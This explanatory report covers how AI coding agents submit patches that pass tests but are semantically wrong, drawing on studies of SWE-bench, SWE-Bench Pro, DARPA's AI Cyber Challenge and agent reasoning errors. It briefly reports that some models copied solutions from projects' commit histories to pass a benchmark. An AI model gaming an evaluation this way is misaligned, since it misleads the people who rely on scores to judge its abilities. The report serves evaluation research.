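# Detecting semantically incorrect code changes by AI coding agents when the tests pass

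## What passing tests show about a code change, and what they leave open

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits a software project's files, runs commands and submits a code change with little human help. Some faulty changes are easy to catch because the program no longer compiles or a test fails. A semantic error is harder to catch because the program runs and passes every test, but does not do what the person who requested the change wanted.

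An agent starts from the repository, which holds all the project's files, and a text that describes the work, such as a bug report or a feature request (an "issue" on the hosting site GitHub). It returns a patch, or diff, which lists the lines to add and remove. In a working team, the patch usually arrives as a pull request, with a title and a description, and somebody reviews it before merging it into the project. The text is much shorter than the code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned 2,294 GitHub issues into tasks for language models, and in these tasks the issue text averaged 195 words and the codebase about 438,000 lines.

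Most projects also have a test suite. Each test runs a piece of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. If that piece depends on something outside the program, such as a payment service, the test often replaces the dependency with a mock that returns prepared answers. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, but the code then runs against the mock author's assumptions about the real service, and an agent with write access can change those assumptions. A test oracle is whatever decides whether a result is right. In an ordinary test, the oracle is the expected value that a programmer typed in.

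### A refund limit that passes its tests

Suppose that an online shop's existing code pays out any refund that a member of staff enters. The shop gives an agent this task: total refunds on a charge may never exceed the charge. The agent writes:

```python
def refund(charge, amount):
    if amount > charge.amount:
        raise RefundError("refund exceeds charge")
    payments.send_refund(charge.id, amount)
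    charge.refunded += amount
```

Two tests cover the change, both on a charge of 100. One checks that a refund of 50 succeeds, and the other checks that a refund of 150 fails. Both tests pass. Suppose a customer then returns two items, one after the other, for 60 each. Both refunds go through because each is smaller than the charge, and the shop has refunded 120 on a sale of 100. A real payment service might refuse the second refund, but a mock that always returns "success" would not.

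The condition should have been `charge.refunded + amount > charge.amount`. On a fresh charge, `charge.refunded` is zero, so the correct and incorrect conditions are equivalent. No test that makes a single refund on a fresh charge can distinguish them, whatever the amount, so adding more such tests to the existing two would not help. A passing suite shows that the program gave the expected answers on the tested inputs. It supports conclusions about untested inputs only to the extent that the tests include inputs on which a correct program and an incorrect one would differ.

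Four things can disagree in a change like this one:

| | In the refund example |
|---|---|
| What the requester wanted | The shop never pays back more than it took |
| What the task text states | Total refunds on a charge may never exceed the charge |
| What the tests check | One refund of 50 succeeds, one refund of 150 fails |
| What the code does | Refuses any single refund larger than the charge |

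Running the test suite only checks the code against the tests. In the shop's case, the code agrees with the tests, but the tests don't match the task text. The task text can also fail to match what the shop wants. If the shop did not want failed refunds to count toward the limit, and nobody wrote that down, an agent could follow the text exactly and still deliver the wrong program.

A semantic error is a fault that makes a valid, running program behave differently from what the requester intended, whether or not the tests pass. Reviewers rarely have direct access to that intention, so in practice they compare the code with the purpose stated in the task, issue or description, that is, what should change and what should stay the same.

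Crashes, style faults and security holes are different categories from semantic errors, though some can overlap with them. A style fault, such as a badly named variable, doesn't change behaviour. Recognising a crash requires no knowledge of the code's purpose, which is why *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) classes crash detection as an "implicit" oracle. A security hole may or may not be a semantic error. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to repair code that built a shell command from outside input and ran it. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the shell call. The tests, which used only harmless inputs, passed. The whole purpose of the change was to close the security hole, so leaving it open was also a semantic error. If the task had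 been to add a new report format, and the agent's code had produced the right report but introduced a security hole, the stated purpose would not have helped to find it.

### The oracle problem

Barr and colleagues describe the oracle problem as the challenge of telling a program's desired behaviour for a given input from potentially incorrect behaviour. This is separate from the problem of finding inputs. By the time of their survey, researchers had worked on generating test inputs automatically for nearly four decades, but that work had not settled what the program should do with the inputs. A tool that tried random sequences of refunds would soon try two refunds of 60 and find that both succeed, but without the sentence in the task it would have no basis for reporting a problem.

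Barr and colleagues sort the possible sources of a test's verdict into formal specifications, oracles that testers derive from other material such as an earlier version of the program, and implicit signs of trouble like crashes. When none of these is adequate, the last source is a human, who may know of expectations and norms that exist only informally. Few projects have a formal specification, so automated tools rely heavily on the earlier version. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) calls this the regression oracle, meaning that the program should keep doing whatever it did before.

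That rule protects existing features, but it does not help with behaviour the requester wants to change. The shop's old code let both refunds of 60 through, so a test built from the old behaviour would pass on the agent's faulty version and fail on a correct one. Harman and colleagues also describe a "Regression Only Trap", which occurs when a test generator keeps only tests that pass on the current version of the code. Such tests cannot catch a fault introduced in that version. For the agent's refund function, the generator would record two successful refunds of 60 as the expected result.

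Barr and colleagues compare an oracle with the ground truth, a conceptual oracle that always gives the right answer but is available only in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. In general, it cannot be both. These definitions concern single runs of a program, but they extend naturally to a test suite used to accept or reject whole patches. An unsound suite accepts the refund change, while an incomplete one rejects a correct patch because it solves the problem in a way the test writer did not foresee.

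### Plausible but incorrect patches

Researchers in automated program repair encountered unsound test suites well before language models wrote patches. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined three repair systems, each of which generated many candidate patches for a buggy program and kept those that passed its test suite. They call a patch plausible if the patched program produces correct outputs for all inputs in the suite. They asked separately whether the patch was correct, meaning that it eliminated the defect.

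GenProg, one of the systems, reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects. For 37 of those 55, none of the patches was plausible, because some of the acceptance tests checked only that the program exited with code 0 and ignored its output. The other 18 defects had a plausible patch, and 2 of them had a correct one.

Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion of functionality, such as cutting a block of code or returning early from a function. The test suites exercised the deleted code only lightly, so the tests still passed, though some of the patches opened new security vulnerabilities. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, slightly better than GenProg on both counts. When they reran GenProg on the defects it had patched wrongly, using tests that exposed the bad patches,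 GenProg produced no patches.

These proportions do not carry over to present-day agents, which read the issue and the surrounding code, whereas GenProg searched more or less blindly. The explanation given by Qi and colleagues probably does carry over. They suggest that a test suite that suits human developers may not suit a patch generator that works with less context. A developer who writes a fix already knows roughly what the program is for and uses the tests to catch slips. The same tests are a much weaker filter when nothing else would keep a misunderstanding out of the merged code.

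### How SWE-bench grades a patch

AI companies have nonetheless compared their coding agents using benchmarks in which a change succeeds if it passes the tests. The best known is SWE-bench, which Jimenez and colleagues built from merged pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. They chose only pull requests that resolved an issue and changed test files. The model gets the issue text and the repository as it stood before the human fix, but not the tests from the pull request.

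The grader restores the repository to its earlier state, adds the tests from the original pull request, applies the model's patch, and runs the test files that the pull request edited. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they represent the requested behaviour. The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both times and check for regressions, where a change accidentally breaks working behaviour. The model gets credit only if every test in both groups passes. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a partial fix therefore counts the same as no valid patch.

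How severe the rule is depends on what the tests cover. The shop's suite had two tests, while the median SWE-bench task has 51 for behaviour that should stay the same and one for behaviour that should change.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, also point out that SWE-bench does not run test files that the original pull request left unchanged, even if the model's patch affects the code they cover. They describe one wrong patch that earned full credit. SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, had a bug that appeared when automatic evaluation was off. It refused to create an ordinary two-dimensional point and wrongly reported that its coordinates were imaginary. An agent called CodeStory changed the code to check for imaginary coordinates only when evaluation is on. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but with evaluation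 off, SymPy now accepted a point with a coordinate that really was imaginary, which the developers' own fix still rejects. CodeStory had disabled the check, much as GenProg used to do, whereas the developers repaired it. Wang and colleagues found enough other wrong patches with full credit to conclude that published scores were too high.

### Tests that fail correct changes

Tests can also reject correct changes. OpenAI had experts review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three experts per task, and in August 2024 it published 500 that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examines 138 of the 500 that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests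 were too narrow and enforced implementation details that the task never mentioned. In 18.8%, they were too wide and checked for functionality that the task didn't ask for. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

One narrow case comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the human author chose and that does not appear in the issue. A model that solves the problem under any other name fails with an import error. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to exclude tasks whose tests call functions introduced by the fix, but they missed this one. A wide case comes from SymPy again. The original pull request fixed three issues, but the benchmark's task text describes only one of them. Models often repaired that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

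The figure of 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that were audited, so it represents about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. The other 362 were not audited. The audit also selected tasks that a model often failed, which is a good way to find tests that are too strict but a poor way to find tests that are too lax, because models tend to pass tasks with lax tests.

A model can also pass the tests without having understood the request, by remembering details of the project. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company judged almost impossible to solve from the task text alone. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the text does not explicitly specify. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

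OpenAI recommended that developers move to SWE-Bench Pro, which looked like it would fix much of this. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, collected 1,865 longer tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 repositories. The agent gets the problem statement, a list of human-written requirements and, where needed, the names of the classes and functions that the tests expect. People checked every test for relevance and removed those that were too broad.

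Later in 2026 OpenAI audited the public tasks as well, and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the 731 public tasks), and a separate panel of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). An independent audit in a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15 to 24% of tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests. Unlike OpenAI's figure, that range does not include tasks that are too lenient.

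Most of the faults that OpenAI lists can make correct patches fail: tests that are too strict, prompts that leave out what the hidden tests enforce, and prompts that point toward the wrong behaviour. Low-coverage tests instead let an incomplete fix pass, as in the refund example. The two reviews differed most on low coverage, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the supervised agents in 4.1%. Reviewers could easily disagree about this fault, since spotting it means thinking of an input that nobody wrote down. Even the higher figure may be an undercount, because neither group looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

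The best models' pass rate on the public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the total. Lax tests could explain some of those passes, and lucky guesses or memorized solutions could explain others. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after discovering this.

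OpenAI attributes the faults to the tests' original purpose. Maintainers and contributors wrote them to validate one specific change, often after a long discussion of what it should do, and did not intend them to judge every possible solution.

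## How often changes that pass the tests are still wrong

Published estimates of the share of passing patches that are wrong range from about one in ten to about one in two. To make these estimates, researchers judged the patches again by a stricter standard than the original tests. They have run extra tests, compared agents' patches with the human fix, and asked experienced programmers to read them. "Wrong" means something different under each method.

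### Solved issues in SWE-bench

Wang and colleagues used two steps to retest the patches that had been counted as correct on SWE-bench Verified for three agents: CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands.

First they ran all of each project's test files, including those that SWE-bench skips. On average, 7.8% of the patches that SWE-bench had counted as correct failed. There is little doubt that these patches are wrong, because they broke something that the developers had already written a test for.

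In the second step, the team looked for errors that no existing test covers. They built PatchDiff, a tool that gives a language model the agent's patch, the developers' patch and a function that the change affects. The model then has to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. PatchDiff produced such a test for 29.6% of the credited patches.

An issue often allows more than one reasonable solution, so a patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix may still be correct. The researchers therefore read 77 of the differing patches alongside the issue and the developers' fix, and judged 22 of them (28.6%) certainly incorrect. In 46.8% of the 77, the agent and the developers implemented a similar idea in slightly different ways. In 27.3%, the agent changed more behaviour than the developers did.

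Multiplying the two shares gives about 8.5% of credited patches. The paper's estimate is 11.0%, presumably because it also counts patches that fail the wider test suite. By the paper's estimate, crediting these incorrect patches inflates the agents' scores by a little over 6 percentage points. The true share could well be higher, because "certainly incorrect" leaves out the doubtful cases and PatchDiff relied on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to generate inputs on which two patches might differ. Nobody read the patches for which it found no difference.

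An earlier study found a higher rate for an older agent. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined the Verified tasks that SWE-Agent with GPT-4 had supposedly solved, and classed 12.5% of the fixes as incorrect and 9.8% as incomplete. Its figure of 55% "suspicious" fixes also includes cases where the solution had leaked into the task. Leakage is a good reason to distrust a score, but a leaked solution can still be correct code.

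No one seems to have published a repeat of the PatchDiff measurement on a 2026 agent. The closest study used the same benchmark with a different judge.

### What maintainers would merge

In a study reported in March 2026, four active maintainers from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of these pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a human or an AI had written each change. They had to accept it or request changes, as they would in their normal work, and give their main reason for any rejection.

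Maintainers also disagree with each other and with their own earlier decisions, so the study included 47 of the original human patches. The projects had merged all 47, but the four maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

The study counts that 68% as a score of 100%, so an agent whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets a normalised score of 50%. On this scale, the agents' merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than their test-based scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after adjusting for how often the maintainers rejected human work.

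It would be a mistake to read this as "half of passing patches are wrong". The maintainers could reject a patch for three main reasons:

- **Core functionality:** the patch does not resolve the issue, or the solution has bugs.
- **Broken code elsewhere:** the patch solves the issue but damages another part of the project.
- **Code quality:** the patch is verbose, say, or ignores the project's conventions.

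Only the first two are semantic errors.

The mix of reasons for rejection also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had problems with core functionality. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would have failed the tests with earlier models had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. The gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate therefore overstates the rate of semantic errors, and by a different amount for each model.

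The set-up probably made the agents look worse than they would in practice, because they had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. The maintainers also couldn't run the project's automated checks, which may have made them more cautious or more likely to miss a bug. The newest agent in the study used Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, so the results don't directly measure 2026 models.

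### Security patches that only stop the crash

Semantic errors are easier to isolate in security repair, because code quality matters less and the purpose of the patch is usually clear. The task starts with an input that makes the program crash or hang. A typical automatic check rebuilds the program with the agent's patch, replays that input, and runs the existing tests.

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition in which teams built systems to find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final, which contained 63 vulnerabilities, most of them planted by the organisers. To learn which of these a basic tool could patch, they later ran two patching agents under laboratory conditions. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. The other, MultiRetrieval,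 came from the winning team's system and is a minimal agent that searches the code and writes a patch. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. The results below are for these two agents, not the finalists' complete systems.

Each agent received the crashing input and the crash report. Two experts then checked the patches that had passed all the automatic checks:

| | Passed all automatic checks | Semantically incorrect |
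|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (37.7%) |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (45.6%) |

The remaining 33 and 31 match the number of vulnerabilities that each agent could patch correctly across three runs. The counts therefore appear to be per vulnerability, using the best of its three runs, so the share of individual patches that were wrong may have been higher.

One common error was in how the agents fixed loops that never end on certain inputs. Several of these cases were in PDFBox, a Java library for reading PDF files. The agents often added a fixed limit on the number of iterations, so the program stops in time and the replay passes. But the fault that kept the loop from ending is still there, and the program does useless work until it reaches the limit. The patch could also cause a new failure, because a legitimate document that needs more iterations than the limit allows could now come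 out incomplete.

Other patches removed the vulnerability but also changed other behaviour. In Commons Compress, a library for archive files, the correct fix was to check that links inside an archive do not point outside the target folder. One patch rewrote relative links as absolute paths while unpacking, which the existing tests did not cover.

Among the more accurate finalists, 16 to 21% of patches were semantically incorrect. These finalists tended to replay several crashing inputs instead of one, to try random variations of inputs after patching (fuzzing), or to have a language model criticise the patch before submission. These checks may explain their lower error rates, but the finalists also chose which patches to submit, and nobody has tested each technique separately.

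The winning team, Team Atlanta, repeated the exercise with newer agents in *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026). The team tested ten combinations of agent and model on the same 63 vulnerabilities, using models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro, and reviewed all 630 patches by hand. The best combinations correctly patched about 45 of the 63, up from 33 for Claude Code in the earlier test. Among patches that passed the automatic checks, about 20% were still wrong for the best combination and about 40% for the worst.

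The team ran each combination only once, so small differences between combinations mean little. The earlier figure of 33 benefited from three runs, which suggests the real improvement in correct patches is somewhat larger than it appears.

Team Atlanta also sorted the 145 semantically incorrect patches by type, counting some under more than one. The largest group, with 55 entries, fixed the bug but changed or broke normal behaviour. For example, several agents correctly added a check for a missing value but also made the function return early and skip the rest of its work. Another 38 entries treated the symptom and left the cause. In 28, the patch addressed the right defect, but its check was too weak. The reviewers could not agree on 4 entries, so even expert review does not always settle whether a patch is right.

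### Results from models of mid-2026

The most recent evidence also comes from security. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) first examined SEC-bench, an existing benchmark of 300 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from mid-2026, passed 97.3% of the tasks. To pass, a patched program only needs to stop crashing on the one input supplied with the task.

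One of their examples is a bug in mruby, a small interpreter for the Ruby language. Its compiler translates a program into bytecode, which a virtual machine runs. Both use the convention that up to 14 arguments to a function are passed separately, while 15 or more are packed into an array. In one kind of assignment, a keyword argument and the assigned value take up two additional places, so the compiler should have started packing at 13 positional arguments, but it started at 14. With exactly 13, the virtual machine counted 15 arguments and treated the first one as an array, which caused a read outside the permitted memory.

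The developers corrected the compiler. An agent instead added a check to the virtual machine that the first argument is an array. This stops the reported crash, but a similar assignment to an array still triggers the bad read through a routine the agent did not change. Worse, if the first argument is an array, the check succeeds, the virtual machine unpacks that array as though it held the full list of arguments, and the program silently calculates an answer from the wrong data instead of crashing.

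The agent made its change in the virtual machine, where the crash occurred. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol often did this. On 92 SEC-bench tasks, the developers fixed the bug outside the functions listed in the crash report. On 64% of those tasks, the agent changed a listed function and still passed.

Shen and colleagues therefore built a benchmark, PatchBench, from 213 tasks in which the right fix lies outside those functions. They had also found that about a quarter of agents' patches on SEC-bench closely resembled the developers' historical fix, so they moved old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the code and changed the surrounding lines.

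They then tested 11 agents with increasingly strict checks. The top three passed the single crashing input on more than 97% of tasks. Adding further crashing inputs lowered their pass rates to between 75 and 82%. The last check also required correct behavior on harmless inputs: no memory errors, the same output state as a program with the reference fix, and no failures in the project's working unit tests. About half of the tasks still passed. Across all 11 agents, checking only the single input inflated the solve rate by a factor of 1.83 on average.

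The figure of "half" has a narrow meaning here. The researchers deliberately picked tasks where patching at the crash site is a mistake. The first check was also weaker than an ordinary test suite, because it used only one input, and some of the patches that passed it but were later rejected failed the project's own tests. The final check was an automatic comparison with the reference fix. The researchers audited the reference fixes by hand, but a patch that behaves differently in some acceptable way could still count as wrong.

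Company research from August 2026 supports the same conclusion but gives even less detail about the tests. In 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, 26% of patches fixed the vulnerability without a security regression or an erroneous change to the application. The share was 31% when the models received carefully checked guidance and 15% when the guidance about the cause or the fix was incorrect. EnGenious' *Your AI Agent Says the Vulnerability Is Fixed* (2026) reports that the study covered 6,080 patches for six vulnerabilities, written by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. These percentages cover all the patches, including any that a test suite would have caught, so the remaining 74% is not the error rate among patches that pass the tests. With only six vulnerabilities, one unusually hard case could also change the average a lot.

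No comparable measurement appears to exist for models from mid to late 2026 on ordinary bug fixes and new features. The best available evidence on those tasks is still the maintainers' review, in which the newest model is Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Vulnerabilities behind passing checks

Bai and colleagues looked for security weaknesses in patches that had passed functional checks. They gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks and obtained 1,030 usable runs. A static analysis tool and a scoring rule based on risky code patterns flagged 252 of the passing patches. The researchers read these and confirmed 170 security failures. In 39 of the 170, the agent had added a partial defence that an attacker could probably still get around.

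"Wrong" in this study means that the code contains a security weakness relevant to the task. The researchers divided the 170 cases by how the weakness got there:

| Type | Cases | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 82 (48.2%) | Left out a protection that the task called for |
| Introduction | 52 (30.6%) | Added a vulnerability that was not there before |
| Inadequacy | 36 (21.2%) | Added a protection that does not fully work |

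The largest group within omission was 42 patches that kept a dangerous function call from the original code. Omission and inadequacy are semantic errors, like the unrepaired shell command. Many of the introduced vulnerabilities are harder to classify because they lie outside the change's stated purpose. In ten cases, for instance, the patch put a password or signing key directly in the code, often in login or session code that otherwise worked.

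The study is better evidence for the kinds of failure that occur than for how common they are with current agents. It does not support a failure rate of 16.5% (170 divided by 1,030), because the researchers chose tasks in the later rounds to find more examples of unusual failures, the 1,030 runs include patches that failed the functional checks, and nobody read the passing patches that the automatic filter had left unflagged. All the runs also used GPT-4o-mini, which was already old when the study appeared in September 2026.

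### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The main results differ in almost every respect that affects the final percentage:

| Measurement | Newest models | What the patches had passed | What counted as wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Agents from before March 2025 | Test files edited in the human pull request | Failure of other developer tests, or a clear error on reading | About 11% (extrapolated) |
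| Maintainers' review | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The same kind of tests | Any reason not to merge | About half (adjusted) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Crash replay and project tests | Experts' judgement | 38% and 46% |
| Team Atlanta | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | Crash replay and project tests | Reviewers' judgement | 20 to 40% |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | One crashing input | More crashes, different output or failed tests | About half (top three agents) |

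The share of passing patches that are wrong depends on how good the agent is, even with the same tests and the same judge. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct patch and 30% of the wrong ones. If an agent gets 40% of its patches right, the suite accepts those and another 18% that are wrong (30% of 60%). So 18 of every 58 accepted patches are wrong, or about 31%. If an agent gets 80% right, 6 of every 86 accepted patches are wrong, or about 7%. The share is higher on harder tasks because the agent makes more mistakes.

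Gaps in the tests matter so much because many failed attempts are semantic errors. In *OmniCode*, Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures of SWE-Agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash on bug-fixing tasks. The largest category was incorrect fixes, where the agent produced a usable patch that did the wrong thing. Changes in the wrong place came second, and empty or invalid patches were much less of a problem. The benchmark's tests caught these errors, but weaker tests would have passed some of these patches.

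The same benchmark gives some idea of how weak agent-written tests can be. Sonwane and colleagues asked agents to write tests for a known bug, and counted an attempt as a success only if the tests passed on the correct fix and failed on a set of plausible wrong fixes. On the C++ tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 25.0% of the time. Without the requirement to reject the wrong fixes, it would have scored 43.8%. For the smaller model Qwen3-32B, the figures were 4.5% and 22.7%. A team that lets an agent write both the change and its tests could therefore see far more wrong changes pass than these studies found with tests written by human developers.

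## How agents misread the goal or the existing code

Before an agent edits anything, it has to work out what the task requires and how the relevant code behaves now. It then compares the two to decide what to change. If it gets one of these steps wrong, it can do everything afterwards correctly and still submit a wrong patch. The tests catch the mistake only if one of them depends on what the agent got wrong.

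*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' beliefs by these steps, and the agents' runs contain examples of each kind.

An agent working on NodeBB, a forum program, misread what the task required. It had to reserve certain tags for privileged users, and it chose case-sensitive matching with the note "Probably exact." But NodeBB converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could type LOCKED and create the reserved tag `locked`.

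An agent working on Navidrome, a music server, assumed that an existing check called `isWritable` protected every change to a playlist. The check covers only changes to the tracks, so the agent's patch still let users overwrite the metadata of other people's public playlists.

An agent can also misjudge what the existing code is missing. One agent believed the code already handled every numbered email field in a record, but the code handled only the first two, so the agent missed work the task required. This error also involves a false belief about what the code does, because an agent has to compare the code with the requirements to find a gap.

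In Teleport, a tool that controls access to servers, the agent had to detect when a database server was unreachable. It wrongly decided that searching the error message for "connection refused" was sufficient. The database driver uses different wording when a connection times out, so the search misses those cases.

The finished patch often does not show which of the agent's beliefs was wrong. The agent that wrote the faulty refund check may have misread "total refunds", or it may have understood the phrase but thought its condition enforced the requirement.

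### Checking the claims in 400 runs

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they act, which contains many statements about the task. Companies usually hide it for commercial models, so Wang, Huang and colleagues used four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B. The newest dates from September 2026. All four used the same simple agent program on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Of the 400 runs, 212 passed the benchmark's tests and 188 failed.

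A separate language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the reasoning at every step and extracted each claim about the task that evidence could confirm or contradict. It excluded plans, open questions, and statements about the agent's own edits. It had to support each claim with a quotation from the reasoning. It had no access to the human fix or the test results, which might have influenced its choice of claims. It extracted 76,537 claims, or about 191 per run. Two of the researchers checked 300 steps by hand and found that 93.3% of the extracted claims were valid and had the right type.

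An agent built on the same model then checked every claim against the original repository. It could run code and read the relevant library documentation, and it had to cite its evidence. To test a claim about a requirement, for instance, it looked for an input that would produce different results under the claimed requirement and the real one. It supported 81.8% of the claims, refuted 11.2%, and could not settle the rest.

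The researchers reviewed 896 of the refuted claims and agreed that 86.3% were faulty. Applying that share to all the refuted claims gives an estimate of 9.6%. This is a lower bound because nobody searched the other claims for errors the checker missed.

| What the claim was about | Share of all claims | Faulty | Faulty claims linked to a patch defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the existing code does | 43.9% | 13.5% | 69 |
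| What the task requires | 31.9% | 5.5% | 61 |
| What a fix achieves | 22.0% | 14.7% | 50 |
| Where the existing code falls short | 2.3% | Over 10% | 2 |

The error rates in the table are the automatic checker's uncorrected results, so they correspond to the overall rate of 11.2%, not the corrected 9.6%.

The agents were much better at stating the requirements than at describing the code. The detailed list of requirements in each SWE-bench Pro task probably helped, but agents have to infer how the code behaves from the parts they have read. With only a two-sentence bug report, I would expect the error rate for requirements to be much higher.

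Of the faulty claims that the researchers confirmed, 53.3% named the right object but misdescribed what it does, and 11.3% referred to a wrong or nonexistent object, such as a misnamed field. In Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, an agent added a `validate` method to the Redis settings and claimed that the configuration loader would call it. The loader validates only the top-level sections, so it never calls the method, and the program accepts invalid settings. Because every name in the claim is real, a reader would have to follow the loader's code to notice the error.

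### Tracing incorrect patches to faulty claims

To find out which faulty claims mattered, the researchers examined the 188 failed runs. For each run, a researcher wrote an edit that made the agent's patch pass the tests and meet the task's requirements, which showed what was wrong with the original patch. The researcher then read the agent's whole chain of thought and looked for any false claim whose correction would have given the agent a chance to avoid the defect. They found 182 such claims in 127 of the 188 runs (67.6%).

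They tested each link by replaying the run up to the moment before submission. They then sent the agent a message correcting the claim and asked it to revise and resubmit its patch. In 162 of the 182 replays (89.0%), the new patch fixed the linked defect. The median revision was only 13 lines.

In one of these runs, an agent was changing how Ansible, a tool for configuring servers, manages firewall rules. The agent believed that whenever a check for a rule failed, the program also had to check whether the rule's chain existed. That is necessary only for user-defined chains. After the correction, the agent skipped the check for built-in chains, and its patch passed all the tests.

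The replays show that the right information was usually enough for the agent to repair the defect. They are weaker evidence that the false claim had caused the defect, because the message also told the agent that something was wrong and roughly where to look. Correcting an unrelated false claim in the same run would have been a useful comparison, but the study doesn't report one. Some of the 188 patches may also have been correct, since OpenAI's audit found that the benchmark's tests reject some valid solutions.

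The test results improved far less often than the patches did. Only 34 of the 182 replays passed more tests, and 21 passed all of them. Correcting every linked claim in a run at once turned 22 of the 188 failures into passes. In many cases the patch still had other defects, and in others the tests did not cover the behaviour the agent had just repaired, as with the reserved tags in NodeBB. A team that looked only at the test results would have concluded that most of these corrections had no effect.

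Older models also often failed because of false beliefs. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. For each run, they identified the error that decided the outcome. In 57.9% of the runs, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. The most common single cause was acting on an unverified assumption (30.7% of runs), and another 14.9% failed because the agent neglected a stated requirement.

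In one run, the agent got an error saying that the command `sudo`, which runs other commands with administrator rights, did not exist. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the requested folder and built everything elsewhere. The decisive error usually came early, at a median of step 7 in runs with a median of 27 steps. Visible signs of trouble, if any, appeared at around step 16.

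### Why the presence of a faulty claim is a poor alarm

In the study by Wang, Huang and colleagues, flagging every run whose reasoning contained a faulty claim would have been barely better than picking runs at random, even though such claims lay behind two-thirds of the failures. This rule would have flagged 391 of the 400 runs, including 205 of the 212 that passed (96.7%). Of the flagged runs, 47.6% had failed, compared with 47% of all runs.

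Counting a run's faulty claims helps only a little in telling whether it failed. Failed runs contained 25.2 faulty claims on average and successful ones 17.9, but failed runs also contained more claims of every kind. The two runs with the most faulty claims, 128 each, passed. The newer models made more faulty claims than their predecessors (60% more for DeepSeek and 130% more for Qwen), although they solved more tasks. The newer models also wrote much longer chains of thought, with about twice as many claims.

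Many false claims do no harm because the agent notices the mistake in time. One agent wrongly assumed that a library treats version 5.4 as equal to version 5.4.0, but a check it had written failed, and it corrected the assumption. In other cases, the patch does not depend on the claim. While adding a workaround for certain websites to the browser qutebrowser, an agent claimed that all the existing workarounds used automatically generated names. One didn't, but the new workaround did, so the patch handled it correctly.

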